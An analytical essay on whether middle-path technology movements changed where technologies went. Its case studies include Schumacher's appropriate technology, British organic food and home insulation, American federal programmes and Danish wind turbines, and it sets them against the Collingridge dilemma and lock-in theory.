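# Did moderate humanist technology movements change where technologies went?

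## What counts as changing where a technology went

Since the 1960s, several groups of reformers have accepted modern technology in principle but asked engineers, companies and governments to redirect it to serve people better. Middle-path movements are organised efforts of this kind. The question is whether each one changed what people built and used, or mainly made existing plans easier to accept.

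The appropriate technology movement promoted small, cheap tools that their users could maintain locally. The economist E. F. Schumacher called these tools intermediate technology. He founded a group in 1966 to develop them, after seeing expensive machinery from rich countries work badly in poor ones.

Governments appoint bioethics commissions to advise on moral questions in medicine and biology. An early American one, the National Commission, set out principles for research on human subjects in its Belmont Report of 1978.

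Responsible research and innovation, or RRI, is a research-policy programme to get scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and adjust what they do. The European Union made it a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its main research fund.

The humane technology movement began in the 2010s among technology workers who objected to digital products designed to capture attention. They want companies to redesign phones and social networks, and mostly do not want to abolish these products.

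These movements are moderate in their attitude to technology, though not always in their politics. Some British advocates of alternative technology, for example, hoped to replace industrial society. The movements are humanist in that they judge a machine or a research programme by what it does to the people who live with it. A refusal campaign, by contrast, seeks to stop a technology. Hess, in *Alternative pathways in science and industry*, draws a similar line between industrial opposition, such as the campaign against nuclear energy, and movements that press for alternatives, such as organic food. The two kinds of movement often run side by side, and a radical group can raise or lower support for moderates in the same cause (the radical flank effect), so credit is hard to assign. In AI, a comparable middle position now lies between a safety camp that wants to slow or restrict the technology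 because of severe risks and an acceleration camp that wants to build it as fast as possible.

### Steering and legitimation

A technology's trajectory is the path it takes over time: which designs people build, how fast, for whom and within what limits. Steering means changing that trajectory from what it would otherwise have been. Legitimation means making a technology or its makers more acceptable without changing the trajectory.

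These verdicts can both be true of one movement, because its demands can have different outcomes. Hess (2005), in *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements*, looked at nutritional therapies, wind energy and open-source software, and found that large corporations tend to take up the product a movement has championed and then redesign it to fit their existing systems. The product's spread is a real change, but the redesign may remove whatever made activists want it.

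A single safeguard, such as a rule against the worst experiments, can both change what researchers do and make the remaining experiments easier to defend. If the public would have stopped the research entirely without the reassurance the rule gave, then the rule changed the technology's trajectory by allowing the research to continue. On the definitions above, that counts as steering, even if it is the opposite of what some supporters of the rule intended.

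Critics of middle-path movements usually worry about co-optation, in which those whom a movement set out to change adopt its language or its people without its main demands. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, worry that RRI can shrink into a discussion of how to carry out a path that powerful interests have already chosen, with little attention to whether it is the right one. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, explains that the sociologist William Gamson used the word more narrowly. For Gamson, co-optation is when the authorities let a movement into decision-making without granting its demands, and pre-emption is when they grant the demands but keep the movement out. Whether a movement had a seat on a committee is therefore weak evidence of whether it steered the technology.

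### The Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem for anyone who wants to redirect a technology. Early on, people can still change the technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is called the Collingridge dilemma, and advocates of responsible research and innovation (RRI) often present their programme as an answer to it.

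Collingridge's own answer relied less on foresight than its later users sometimes suggest. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several options open. Studies of tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle revealed the warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Many small generators are easier to redirect than one giant power station, though society may lose some economies of scale by choosing them.

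Good timing is not enough either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on Collingridge's problem, says control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Movements seldom have legal authority themselves, so they have to rely on someone who does.

Economists use the term lock-in for the difficulty of acting late, when past investment, habits and standards have made a technology costly to redirect. Railway gauge is a clear example. Puffert's *Path dependence* describes how the engineer George Stephenson took a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although most engineers have favoured something wider. The economist Paul David gave three conditions for such an outcome: parts that must fit one another, as wheels fit track;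 benefits that grow as more people use the same thing; and investments that are hard to undo.

Arthur (1989) modeled this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose each of two techniques, A and B, gains one point of value for every ten people who have already adopted it. Some buyers start out valuing A at 10 and B at 8, and others the reverse. At first, each group buys the technique it prefers. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even buyers who preferred B do better with A, and B loses its market. Which technique gets that lead may be a matter of chance.

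A variant shows how the worse technique can win. In it, A starts at 10 and gains one point per ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. After thirty adoptions B would match A, and after ninety it would be worth 31 against A's 19. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, and so does every later buyer.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists, objected that anyone who foresees this can profit by preventing it, for example if B's supplier sells below cost at first and raises the price later. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor for new products in untested markets. A movement's members might also support B before it is profitable, by buying it early, giving their labour or lobbying for a subsidy. If Arthur is right, they need to do so before A pulls ahead, since ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a technology that has already locked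 in.

### Four kinds of effect

Researchers sort the effects of social movements into four kinds. Substantive effects are things that people build or use, such as a new turbine design. Procedural effects are changes in how people make decisions, such as a firm adding environmental criteria to its design process. Structural effects are new institutions, such as an office that assesses technologies. Sensitising effects are changes in public awareness.

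Only substantive effects can count as steering on their own, and only if they are large enough. One demonstration centre with a working windmill does not change the electricity system. Procedural and structural effects count when they change later decisions. An ethics committee that approves every proposal unaltered has probably added paperwork without changing the research, unless researchers had already rewritten their proposals to win its approval.

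Sensitising effects are the furthest from steering and perhaps the easiest to achieve. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) report in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that protest has the most influence on which issues politicians take up at the start of policymaking, and less on whether a law passes and how officials carry it out. A movement can therefore draw wide attention to its issue without changing the product.

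### Five questions

For Amenta and colleagues, showing that a movement had an effect on the state means showing that the benefit in question would not have appeared without it. Applied to a technology, that standard comes down to five questions:

1. What changed? The answer should be a design, a pace, a group of users or a limit. A new mission statement does not qualify.
2. By how much, relative to the whole field?
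3. For how long?
4. Through what mechanism?
5. Against what counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the movement?

Documents help most with the fourth question. A historian can look for evidence that activists changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that passed it, or how quickly and in what way officials carried it out. Sometimes the mechanism is written into law. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* on American bioethics bodies points to a clause that required the health department either to accept the National Commission's recommendations or to explain publicly why it had not. With a clause like that, a historian can trace a recommendation through to the regulation.

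A movement's stated aims are a poor guide to the first question. A movement with a sweeping programme can achieve none of its aims and still win something substantial. The National Academies committee made the same point about commissions, whose most useful effects may fall outside their mandate.

The fifth question is the hardest, even when the answer looks obvious. In 1995 Greenpeace called a boycott of Shell over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Sales fell, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, points out that even here we cannot rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, caused the retreat.

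### Where a counterfactual comes from

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a movement, so they need something else to compare against. The simplest approach is to compare before with after. Chevron faced lawsuits and protests from Greenpeace in 2009, and its green patents rose by two thirds, from an average of 18 a year to 30 in 2010, according to a summary by Católica Lisbon, a business school. The summary is based on *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* (Odziemkowska and Zhu, 2025). An earlier version of that paper, *Friend or Foe*, compared firms that activists had targeted over climate change with similar firms they had not targeted. On average, the targeted firms filed 7% more patent applications on the issue the following year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them suggests how much of the increase in a striking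 case may come from a general rise in green patenting, or from someone having picked the case because it was striking.

Before-and-after comparisons also mislead when a third factor drives both the movement and the change. Suh cites a study of the United States between 1956 and 1979 that tested whether the women's movement had increased legislators' support for women's issues. The study found the link spurious, because growing female employment had both helped the movement and improved women's position. The National Academies committee allowed for this kind of problem when it wrote that gross abuse of research subjects seemed to have become rarer after the National Commission's reports, "whether or not due to" them.

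Comparing places controls for trends that affect all of them. Mehic's *Inventing Green* compares parts of Sweden where rain brought down more fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident with parts that received less. The more exposed areas later produced more green patents, with no change in patents overall. But the difference appeared only in the early 2000s and came from people who had been children at the time of the accident, so a study that ended in 1996 would have found no effect.

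In Mehic's study, rainfall spread the exposure more or less at random, but movements are rarely distributed that way. Activists gather where people already agree with them, so a place with a strong movement might have changed anyway. Ideas also cross borders. If a neighbouring country copies the design a movement favours, comparing the two countries will show no difference even though the movement changed both.

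A third approach compares otherwise similar firms, towns or campaigns with different levels of movement activity. The 7% figure comes from a comparison of this type, and *Friend or Foe* also found that firms which collaborated with activists had 12% more novel patents. Selection can bias these comparisons, because a firm that agrees to work with environmentalists may already have been planning something new, and matching can only adjust for differences the researchers measured. Patents are also a limited measure of change, since a patent is not yet a product in use. Odziemkowska and Zhu found that hostile pressure led mostly to patents close to the firm's existing expertise, which is a fairly modest redirection.

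All three comparisons depend on which cases researchers choose to study. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 54 analyses of movements in leading sociology journals. Labour, black civil rights and feminism had received the most newspaper coverage of the movements studied, and only 3 of the 24 analyses of those three (12.5%) found weak influence or none. For the other movements, it was 13 of 30 (43%), including one that found a negative effect. Middle-path movements in technology are small by comparison, so the higher rate is probably the better starting guess for them. Even that may be too low because of survivorship bias, since few scholars write about movements that left no trace.

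Successes can also be missing from the record, because a movement that helps to prevent a technology, or a harmful version of one, leaves no product as evidence. The Collingridge dilemma makes this worse, since a technology is easiest to change when nobody can yet say with confidence what it will become. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases. Many still need proper analysis, because a technology can also go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to any movement. Early electric cars may have lost to petrol through fashion and habit, but their batteries were also poor enough to explain the loss without any movement or prejudice.

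### Organic food in the supermarket

Organic food in Britain is a small example of how the five questions can lead to different answers about the same movement. The original vision combined organic growing methods with a local food economy supplied by small mixed farms. In the 1970s the growers found a niche in wholefood shops and among people who had moved back to the land. By the mid-2000s supermarkets were playing a major part in spreading organic produce.

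That change was substantive, reached far beyond the original customers and lasted for decades. The mechanism is also fairly clear. Activists and growers had built a small market, and supermarkets entered it on their own terms. They wanted large quantities of packaged, bar-coded produce all year round, of standard size and appearance and at the right price. Those terms favoured large specialist growers over small mixed farms. Around 70% of the produce came from abroad, much of it over great distances, and buyers rejected misshapen produce.

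It is less clear what would have happened without the movement. Supermarkets seem unlikely to have invented the category if nobody had shown that people would pay for organic food, but we can only guess how much organic farming there would have been anyway. The movement therefore has a decent claim to having steered how farmers grow the food. But supermarkets co-opted its ideas about who grows the food and how far it travels, keeping the word "organic" and leaving out the local food economy.

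## 1965–1985: appropriate technology and the closing of its offices

Britain's organic growers were part of the wider appropriate technology movement. Its best-known thinker, the German-born E. F. Schumacher, had advised the governments of Burma and India. In rural India he saw villagers whose tools barely kept them alive and who could not afford the machinery used in rich countries. Modern industry went mostly to the big cities, and he feared that people would move there faster than it could employ them. He wanted engineers to design tools that were more productive than a hoe but cheaper than a tractor.

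The idea offended people at first. Schumacher (1975), in *Intermediate Technology*, recalled that critics in Delhi called him an imperialist and a racist, as if he were withholding modern technology from them. About fifteen months later, an all-India conference took up the idea. Suspicion lingered elsewhere, and a Soviet paper at one international meeting described appropriate technology as a western trick to keep poor countries from developing.

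### The economics of a cheap workplace

Schumacher's economic argument rests on poor countries having plenty of labour but little capital. McRobie (1976), in *Technology*, calculated that £500 million would pay for 100,000 jobs in modern industry, assuming each workplace cost £5,000 to equip, or a million jobs if simpler workplaces cost £500 each. Simple equipment also needs fewer imported materials, and villagers can run and mend it with the skills they already have.

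A large plant produces cheaply only if it can sell what it makes, and rural markets were small, scattered and seasonal. Schumacher was far from the first to worry about diseconomies of scale (Kaplinsky 1990, *Economies of Small*), but he had good examples. In Pakistan, an expert proposed a £5 million brickworks near Karachi that would make a million bricks a week and employ 150 people, at about £33,000 a job. The government turned it down. A specialist Schumacher brought in then looked at the existing run-down brickworks all over the country and thought minor changes could triple their output with hardly any investment and no loss of jobs.

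Schumacher founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London to act on these ideas. Accounts differ on the year, but 1966 is the most common. The group started with a £100 fee for a newspaper article and began by compiling a catalogue of small-scale equipment that British firms still made. By 1975 it had thirty paid staff and got most of its engineering from volunteers, colleges and companies. One college redesigned an old French tool for bending the metal rims of cart wheels. The new tool cost £7 and a village blacksmith could make it, while the cheapest modern machine for the job cost £700 and ran on electricity.

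The group saw itself as a supplier of knowledge. In Botswana it demonstrated underground tanks for catching rainwater, published a handbook and then moved on, expecting useful knowledge to spread by itself. Sometimes it did, and Schumacher later found the same kind of tank in another part of Africa. But an organisation that moves on after publishing a handbook will not usually find out how many people got the tool.

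### Egg trays for Zambia

The best-documented example of the method comes from Zambia, where egg producers had run out of packaging. The country needed about a million trays a year, each holding 36 eggs. A Copenhagen company dominated world egg-tray production. Its smallest machine cost £250,000 and made a million trays a month, so Zambia would have needed it for only one month a year. The company's engineers considered a smaller machine uneconomic.

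Schumacher's group had a London art school redesign the tray so that it could travel without a wooden crate. The University of Reading then built a prototype of a small tray-making machine, and a Scottish manufacturer put the machine on sale. According to Schumacher, it had 2% of the capacity of the Danish machine and cost 2% as much, or £5,000 for a machine that made 20,000 trays a month. Five of these machines could supply Zambia with trays.

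| | Trays sold a year | Cost of machinery | Capital per yearly tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large machine, fully used | 12 million | £250,000 | 2.1p |
| Large machine in Zambia | 1 million | £250,000 | 25p |
| Five small machines in Zambia | 1 million | £25,000 | 2.5p |

At full capacity, the two designs need about the same capital per tray. In a market the size of Zambia's, the small one needs a tenth as much capital per tray as the large one. This comparison leaves out the costs of wages, waste paper and power, and the figures come from the man promoting the machine.

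Schumacher reported lively sales and installations in a number of African countries, without saying how many. A study of packaging in Kenya for UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, included the group's information on the machine in an appendix, so at least some officials were looking at it. The main supplier had already dismissed the idea of a small machine, so one would probably not have appeared in the early 1970s without the group. That makes the machine a case of steering, although in a very small industry.

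### Offices and grants in the United States

American interest came more from the environmental movement and the oil crisis than from foreign aid. Governor Jerry Brown set up an Office of Appropriate Technology in California in 1976. The National Center for Appropriate Technology started in Butte, Montana, the same year and, according to Real Life's *Appropriate Measures*, concentrated on saving energy in low-income communities.

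*An Introduction to AT* (Greene, 1978) describes the movement near its height. When Schumacher toured the United States for six weeks in 1977, governors and senators introduced him, and President Carter received him at the White House. A directory funded by the National Science Foundation listed about 200 American groups and projects. The electric utilities took the movement's ideas seriously enough to devote a whole issue of their trade association's magazine to attacking them.

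Congress was often keener on appropriate technology than the agencies that had to spend the money. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, described the main federal programmes in *An Assessment of Technology for Local Development* (1981), a report that twelve members of Congress had asked for. The figures below come from that report.

| Programme | Start | Purpose | Money |
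|---|---|---|---|
| A.T. International | Law of December 1975 | Tools for poor countries | $20 million authorised over three years |
| National Center for Appropriate Technology | 1976 | Help for low-income Americans | First grant of $400,000 |
| Department of Energy small grants | Pilot in 1977 | Local inventors and projects | Up to $50,000 each |
| National Science Foundation programme | Budget year 1980 | Research and education | $2.5 million authorised |

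In 1978 the federal government spent about $30 million on appropriate technology, which was 1% of its spending on energy research and development and roughly a tenth of 1% of its spending on all research and development. By June 1979 the Department of Energy had received 12,876 proposals for its small grants, requesting a total of $343 million. Staff rated about a fifth of the proposals good to excellent. If those proposals requested the average amount, funding them all would have cost nearly $70 million, more than twice what the government spent on appropriate technology in 1978.

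OTA's report, published in January 1981, found that neither large nor small technologies were consistently better, and that existing federal programmes were working fairly well and needed improvement more than expansion. The case studies had mixed results. A community greenhouse in Cheyenne, Wyoming, gave elderly and disabled volunteers something to do and trained young people for jobs, but it grew little food and could not cover its costs. In Nebraska, low-income farmers got technical advice and a share of the cost, and chose for themselves what to build. About half of their projects were plain energy conservation, and many of their neighbours took similar steps without joining the scheme. Grants worked best as seed money, and projects that continued to depend on them did worse.

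Ronald Reagan became president in the same month. Congress abolished the Community Services Administration, which had funded the National Center, later that year, and the Department of Energy ended its small grants. California's office closed in 1983 under Brown's successor. The National Center survived and still trains small farmers and does energy audits. The American movement had won mostly offices and budgets, which a new administration could remove within a couple of years.

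The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 lasted much longer than the movement's offices. It required electricity companies to buy power from small producers, and it did not depend on an office that could be closed. OTA expected the price the companies paid to determine whether small dams in towns such as Woonsocket, Rhode Island, were worth reviving. The movement deserves at most a small share of the credit for the law.

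### Radicals and home insulation in Britain

British activists preferred the term "alternative technology" and had broader aims for it. Many blamed centralised industry itself for pollution and bad work. They imagined villages and city terraces that grew organic food, heated water with the sun, made gas from sewage and ran their own workshops, and they saw a windmill as an early part of that society. The vision attracted engineers and architects who had come through the student movement. They had a magazine, *Undercurrents*, as well as festivals and university courses. The vision offered little to companies and ministries that were content with industrial society.

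The oil shock of 1973 persuaded the government to put some money into renewable energy. Most of it went to established firms, official laboratories and universities, while small groups got odd jobs such as measuring wind speeds. Wind research concentrated on giant turbines that could feed the national grid, and officials judged them by whether their electricity was as cheap as coal's. Activists had instead asked how people could adapt their lives to the energy that sun and wind provide. The government responded to the crisis mainly by speeding up North Sea oil and gas and expanding nuclear power, which received far more research money than all the renewables together.

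Some activists looked to the trade unions instead. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an engineering company that was cutting jobs, published a plan for the workforce to make socially useful products. Activists who helped with the plan suggested heat pumps, fuel cells and wind turbines. Management rejected the plan, which also divided the movement. People who lived in rural communes thought factory mass production missed the point, while those who worked with the unions doubted that communes would ever draw many people out of the cities. Neither group had access to serious investment. Left-wing councils, notably the Greater London Council, took up similar ideas until Margaret Thatcher's government curbed their powers and abolished the London council in 1986.

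Lawrence Hills, who ran an organic research association, identified part of the problem in 1973 when he wrote to *New Scientist* that alternative technology "is easier mapped than made". Many planned demonstration centres never opened, and others closed when their members found out how hard self-sufficiency was. The Centre for Alternative Technology in Wales survived on visitors' fees, volunteers and donated equipment.

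Home insulation did much better. In the 1970s the Durham branch of the environmental group Friends of the Earth used government job-creation grants to train unemployed people and send them to insulate the homes of pensioners and other poor people. Groups around the country copied it, with support from local councils and from companies that sold insulation. The government eventually turned the idea into a national programme for people who could not afford to heat their homes, and it continued in various forms for decades.

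People could support the insulation work without wanting an ecological society. Ministers had unemployment to deal with, pensioners were cold, and the material was already on the market. High fuel prices would have led many owners to insulate anyway, so the movement can't take credit for insulation in general. It more likely contributed by bringing insulation to people who could not have paid for it, through a service that no one else seems to have offered at the time.

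### What reached users in poor countries

By the early 1980s more than 1,000 organisations worldwide worked on appropriate technology. How widely people used their tools is harder to establish. Polak (2010) wrote in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* that, as far as he knew, "only a handful of tools" from the movement had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. He blamed designers who never asked what a customer could pay. One engineer told him about a combined plough, cultivator and cart for African farmers, but had no idea what it would cost. The project relied on donors' subsidies and wasted millions of dollars before it ended.

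Polak had founded International Development Enterprises, a non-profit that sells tools to poor farmers, so he was arguing for his own method. He based his estimate on experience rather than a survey. But a better estimate is hard to find, because few projects counted users and early writers on appropriate technology tended to treat a working prototype as success.

The treadle pump is the great exception. A farmer steps up and down on two poles, working a pair of pistons that lift water from a shallow well. Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer working for an aid organisation in Bangladesh, designed it around 1980. Polak's organisation later sold it through local workshops and dealers for about $25, including the well. By 2010 the organisation put total sales at more than 2.5 million. That is more than 250 times Polak's threshold, even if each pump served only one person. His claim can still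 be true, because he was counting designs, and one design can reach millions of people while hundreds of others fail.

A similar approach worked in Kenya. ApproTEC, which Martin Fisher and Nick Moon launched in 1991, had tools made locally, including a $76 irrigation pump, and sold them to people who wanted to start a business. *Kick Starting Developing Economies with Relevant Technologies*, in Physics Today, reported that buyers had used the tools to start more than 28,000 businesses, about 60% of them run by women.

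Handpumps for drinking water spread differently. UNICEF and Indian engineers developed the India Mark II in the 1970s, and villages in India and abroad received millions of them. The pump was sturdy and fairly cheap, and Indian factories could make it, so it fits Schumacher's description well. But governments and aid agencies paid for most of these pumps and gave them to villages. They had their own reasons to want clean water, so it is unclear how much the movement contributed to the pump's spread. Upkeep was a weakness, and figures that the Rural Water Supply Network collected in the 2000s suggested that about a third of handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa were out of order.

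Cookstoves had the most disappointing results. Smoke from open fires damages lungs, and a stove that burns wood more efficiently should reduce the smoke and the work of gathering fuel. Schumacher's group, now called Practical Action, began a stove programme in Sri Lanka in 1979, and many governments and charities ran others. Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone later tested a common type, a mud stove with a chimney, in a randomised trial reported in *Up in Smoke*.

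The trial covered about 2,600 households in 44 villages in Odisha, one of India's poorest states. Public lotteries in each village decided who got a stove at the start, who got one about two years later and who waited until the end. Households contributed mud, labour and a small fee. Because the order was random, the later groups showed what would have happened to the first group without the stoves. The researchers followed families for up to four years.

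In the first year, the main cooks in households with new stoves inhaled less smoke, but the difference then disappeared. The researchers found no improvement in lung function or health at any point, and no drop in fuel use. The stove had performed well in the laboratory, but families used it irregularly, kept cooking over their old fires and did not maintain it. The trial tested one design in one region, so it does not rule out a better stove. It shows that a cheap, locally repairable tool can fail because its intended users do not value it enough to repair it.

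### Why so few tools spread

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known explanation of the movement's demise in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). He thought the activists had expected better tools to win on their merits, and so had no strategy for dealing with the institutions that profited from the existing ones. He wrote that the demise could "be dated almost to the hour and minute", to the evening of Reagan's election on 4 November 1980. The New Atlantis quotes this passage but rejects it, arguing that one election could not have killed a movement that was really alive.

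The timing of Reagan's election fits the closing of the federal offices, and some members of the movement had shared Winner's worry before then. Greene found that activists in 1978 were asking whether small technologies could spread while powerful institutions depended on large ones. Others followed the physicist Amory Lovins, who suggested that solar power would also spread political power, because communities with their own energy would need less from the centre. But Reagan's election can't explain why farmers in Africa did not buy a tool carrier, or why the organisations Polak lists, including the main Dutch and German ones, closed later. Even under a friendly president, the movement was getting only 1% of federal energy research money.

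Polak's explanation, that tinkerers led the movement and ignored the market, fits the treadle pump and the tool carrier well. The stove trial partly supports it, since a company that sold stoves would have noticed sooner that people did not much want them. However, the India Mark II and British home insulation both reached large numbers of people who never paid the full price. They could do so because a government or an aid agency had the money to buy them. So Polak seems right that somebody has to want the product enough to pay for it, but wrong if he means that this must be the user.

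The tools may also have been uneconomic. Two economists argued about this in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in 1987. Richard Eckaus thought the movement had made large claims on thin evidence. Frances Stewart replied that efficient small-scale methods did exist, and that government policies favoured large firms and imported machines.

McRobie calculated that workplaces costing £500 instead of £5,000 would create ten times as many jobs for the same money. But if each cheaper workplace produces less than a tenth as much, the country ends up with more jobs and less output. The egg-tray machine avoids this loss because it has 2% of the capacity for 2% of the cost. A hand tool that saves capital by making the work very slow may well not. Eckaus was therefore right to ask for evidence case by case, and Stewart was right that some small-scale technologies don't reduce output. Cheap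 loans or import licences for big firms can also make a good small machine look worse than it is.

Even an efficient small tool may not help the people it is meant for. Willoughby's *Technology Choice* (1990) cites Indian research on biogas digesters, which make cooking gas from dung. In villages where a few families owned most of the land, small household digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants. Larger digesters owned jointly by groups of peasants would have helped the poor more. Willoughby concludes that appropriate technology should mean technology that fits its setting, including local politics, rather than small technology as such.

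The explanation that fits the most cases is that activists rarely enlisted anyone with money and factories. Tools spread when they or others did. The treadle pump had workshops and dealers, the India Mark II had UNICEF and Indian manufacturers, and home insulation had job-creation grants and companies with material to sell. By 1975 Schumacher's group was in touch with about 500 British firms that could help design and make a machine, but somebody still had to order it in quantity.

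This also helps explain why the British radicals struggled. To win over a ministry or a manufacturer, they would have had to let it use the technology for its own purposes, and many of them thought that would defeat the point of the technology. Their caution was understandable, given what supermarkets later did to organic food. But refusing such partners left the design of British wind power to a state electricity monopoly that wanted giant turbines, while Danish activists found farm-machinery makers and co-operatives willing to build small ones.

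## 1973 to today: Danish wind turbines

Denmark depended heavily on imported oil when the price quadrupled in 1973. Its electricity companies had been preparing for nuclear power since the 1950s and now presented it as the natural answer. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, recalls the director of the electricity companies' association telling people they could discuss it as much as they liked, "but nuclear power you will get". The government's first energy plan, in 1976, also included nuclear power.

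Opposition to nuclear power grew as Sweden built a nuclear plant at Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) describes how the campaign group OOA, founded in 1974, made contacts among researchers and gained access to discussions in parliament. OOA also offered an alternative, the self-sufficient village, which was close to what Schumacher's British admirers had in mind. Members of the Danish Academy of Technical Sciences worked out scenarios for wind power and proposed that the government test it.

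Denmark ruled out nuclear power in 1985, a year before the Chernobyl accident. Graversen, in *From tendencies to genuine innovation policy*, dates the rejection to the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the 1976 plan. If 1985 is right, opponents of nuclear power had a strong reason for about ten years to show that wind could work.

### Carpenters, students and blacksmiths

The activists could model their turbines on one still standing at Gedser. Johannes Juul had built the 200 kW machine in the 1950s with an electricity company and a committee of the trade ministry. It had three blades on the windward side of the tower, with tips that could turn to slow the rotor. According to Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience*, it ran in regular service from 1959 to 1967. The researcher Hoffman, quoted in the blog post *(Wind) Power to the People*, says the energy sector then lost interest in wind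 once nuclear power looked like a serious alternative.

In 1975 a carpenter, Christian Riisager, connected a home-made turbine to the grid without permission. The story goes that he watched his meter run backwards, saw that nothing in the neighbourhood had broken, and only then asked the local electricity company. No rule covered his case. The companies' association wrote guidelines that let turbines connect and paid their owners a modest price. *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) says the story may be apocryphal, but Riisager did go on to sell turbines. Three quarters of the 24 wind turbines in Denmark by 1979 were his.

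Other self-builders worked from a 1976 handbook on sun and wind. One of its editors made his first turbine in an unheated former hen house, according to WindsOfChange, a website on the pioneers.

The next advance came from Tvind, a radical school on the west coast in the tradition of the Danish folk high schools, which have taught adults since the 19th century. Between 1975 and 1978, teachers, students and volunteers at Tvind built what was then the largest wind turbine in the world, to prove to the government that Denmark did not need nuclear reactors. They used a ship's propeller shaft, a gearbox from a Swedish copper mine and a generator from a Swedish paper mill. Engineers from the Technical University of Denmark helped. The turbine was still running in 2021.

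Tvind's giant turbine was not purely amateur work and was never mass-produced, but it influenced the industry through its blades. The builders borrowed a method from the German engineer Ulrich Hütter, in which the glass fibres run the whole length of the blade and wrap around the bolt holes at its root. They used the same method on a much smaller 11 kW turbine and let anyone copy its blades. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, bought the mould and started selling blades in 1977, before which none of the experimenters had had a good set.

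NIVE, a group of activists, engineers and millwrights in north-west Jutland, then designed a standard 22 kW turbine. It combined Grove-Nielsen's blades with gearboxes, generators and brakes that factories already mass-produced for other purposes. Gipe reports in *Henning Holst's Short History of the Danish Wind Industry* that Preben Maegaard, one of the pioneers, insisted on making the critical components available to every manufacturer.

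In the autumn of 1978, two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun too fast and destroyed themselves. He stopped production and looked for a brake that could not fail. Juul had already solved the problem at Gedser with his turning blade tips. Grove-Nielsen and two turbine builders, Karl Erik Jørgensen and Henrik Stiesdal, adapted the idea so that when the rotor ran too fast, centrifugal force pushed the tips out and turned them. Grove-Nielsen was supplying replacement blades that winter.

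Vestas, which made farm equipment and truck cranes, bought a turbine from Jørgensen's firm in 1979 and later bought the rights to the design. Nordtank, which made tank trucks, and an irrigation equipment maker later called Bonus entered the business at about the same time. The recession had left Danish engineering firms with spare capacity. By 1981 about 20 manufacturers in four countries were buying blades of Grove-Nielsen's design, and most of their turbines looked alike.

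### Published results, a test station and a subsidy

Turbine owners formed an association in 1978. The magazine *Naturlig Energi* listed the turbines on the market with users' ratings and reports of how much electricity they produced. Buyers and competing manufacturers could see which models broke down. According to an account quoted in Herman's *Wind Energy Innovation Systems* (2012), manufacturers found that each turbine they had sold became a good or bad advertisement.

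In the same year, the government opened a test station for small turbines at Risø, a national laboratory that also housed two experimental nuclear reactors. From 1979 the state paid 30% of the cost of a new turbine if the test station had approved the model, so every Danish manufacturer had to take its turbines to Risø. The engineers there saw the faults in every firm's turbines and how each firm fixed them, and useful solutions passed from one firm to another. At first, the approval rule also kept foreign turbines out of the Danish market.

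The law required electricity companies to connect private turbines and buy their power at a fairly high price. Germany had no such law at the time, and its market stayed very small. As turbines became cheaper, the Danish government reduced the subsidy to 10% in 1988 and ended it in 1989.

The activists deserve some credit for these policies. Riisager's unauthorised connection led to the first grid rules, and the anti-nuclear campaign had put wind power on the political agenda. But the ministries also wanted to import less oil and create work for industry, and might have subsidised wind for those reasons alone.

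### Enlarging a small turbine or starting with a giant

The American, German and Swedish governments expected the largest turbines to produce the cheapest electricity, as the largest power stations had. NASA ran the most expensive programme and hired companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Westinghouse. Its turbines went from 200 kW to 2,000 kW in about two years. The Danish company Bonus went from 22 kW to 30 kW and then, in 1981, to 55 kW.

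Gipe and Möllerström compiled the lifetime operating hours of the large machines:

| Turbine | Country | Installed (about) | Power | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1, General Electric | United States | 1979 | 2,000 kW | None recorded |
| Growian, MAN | Germany | 1983 | 3,000 kW | 420 |
| WTS-4, Hamilton Standard | United States | 1982 | 4,000 kW | 7,200 |
| Mod-5b, Boeing | United States | 1987 | 3,200 kW | 20,561 |
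| Nibe B, state programme | Denmark | 1980 | 630 kW | 29,400 |
| Tjæreborg, electricity company | Denmark | 1988 | 2,000 kW | 44,000 |
| Tvind, school | Denmark | 1978 | 1,000 kW | 103,000 |

Growian ran for the equivalent of two and a half weeks before its owners took it down in 1987. About 55 of the 55 kW machines would have matched its power. Growian's owners lost all their output when it broke down, but they would have lost less than 2% if one of 55 smaller machines had failed.

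The expected economies of scale did not appear, because giant turbines needed specially made parts and special repair equipment. Engineers also learned slowly because they had only a handful of these machines to learn from. A fault in a 22 kW turbine cost little, and the manufacturer could correct it in the next batch. The giant turbines fit Collingridge's description of an inflexible technology well.

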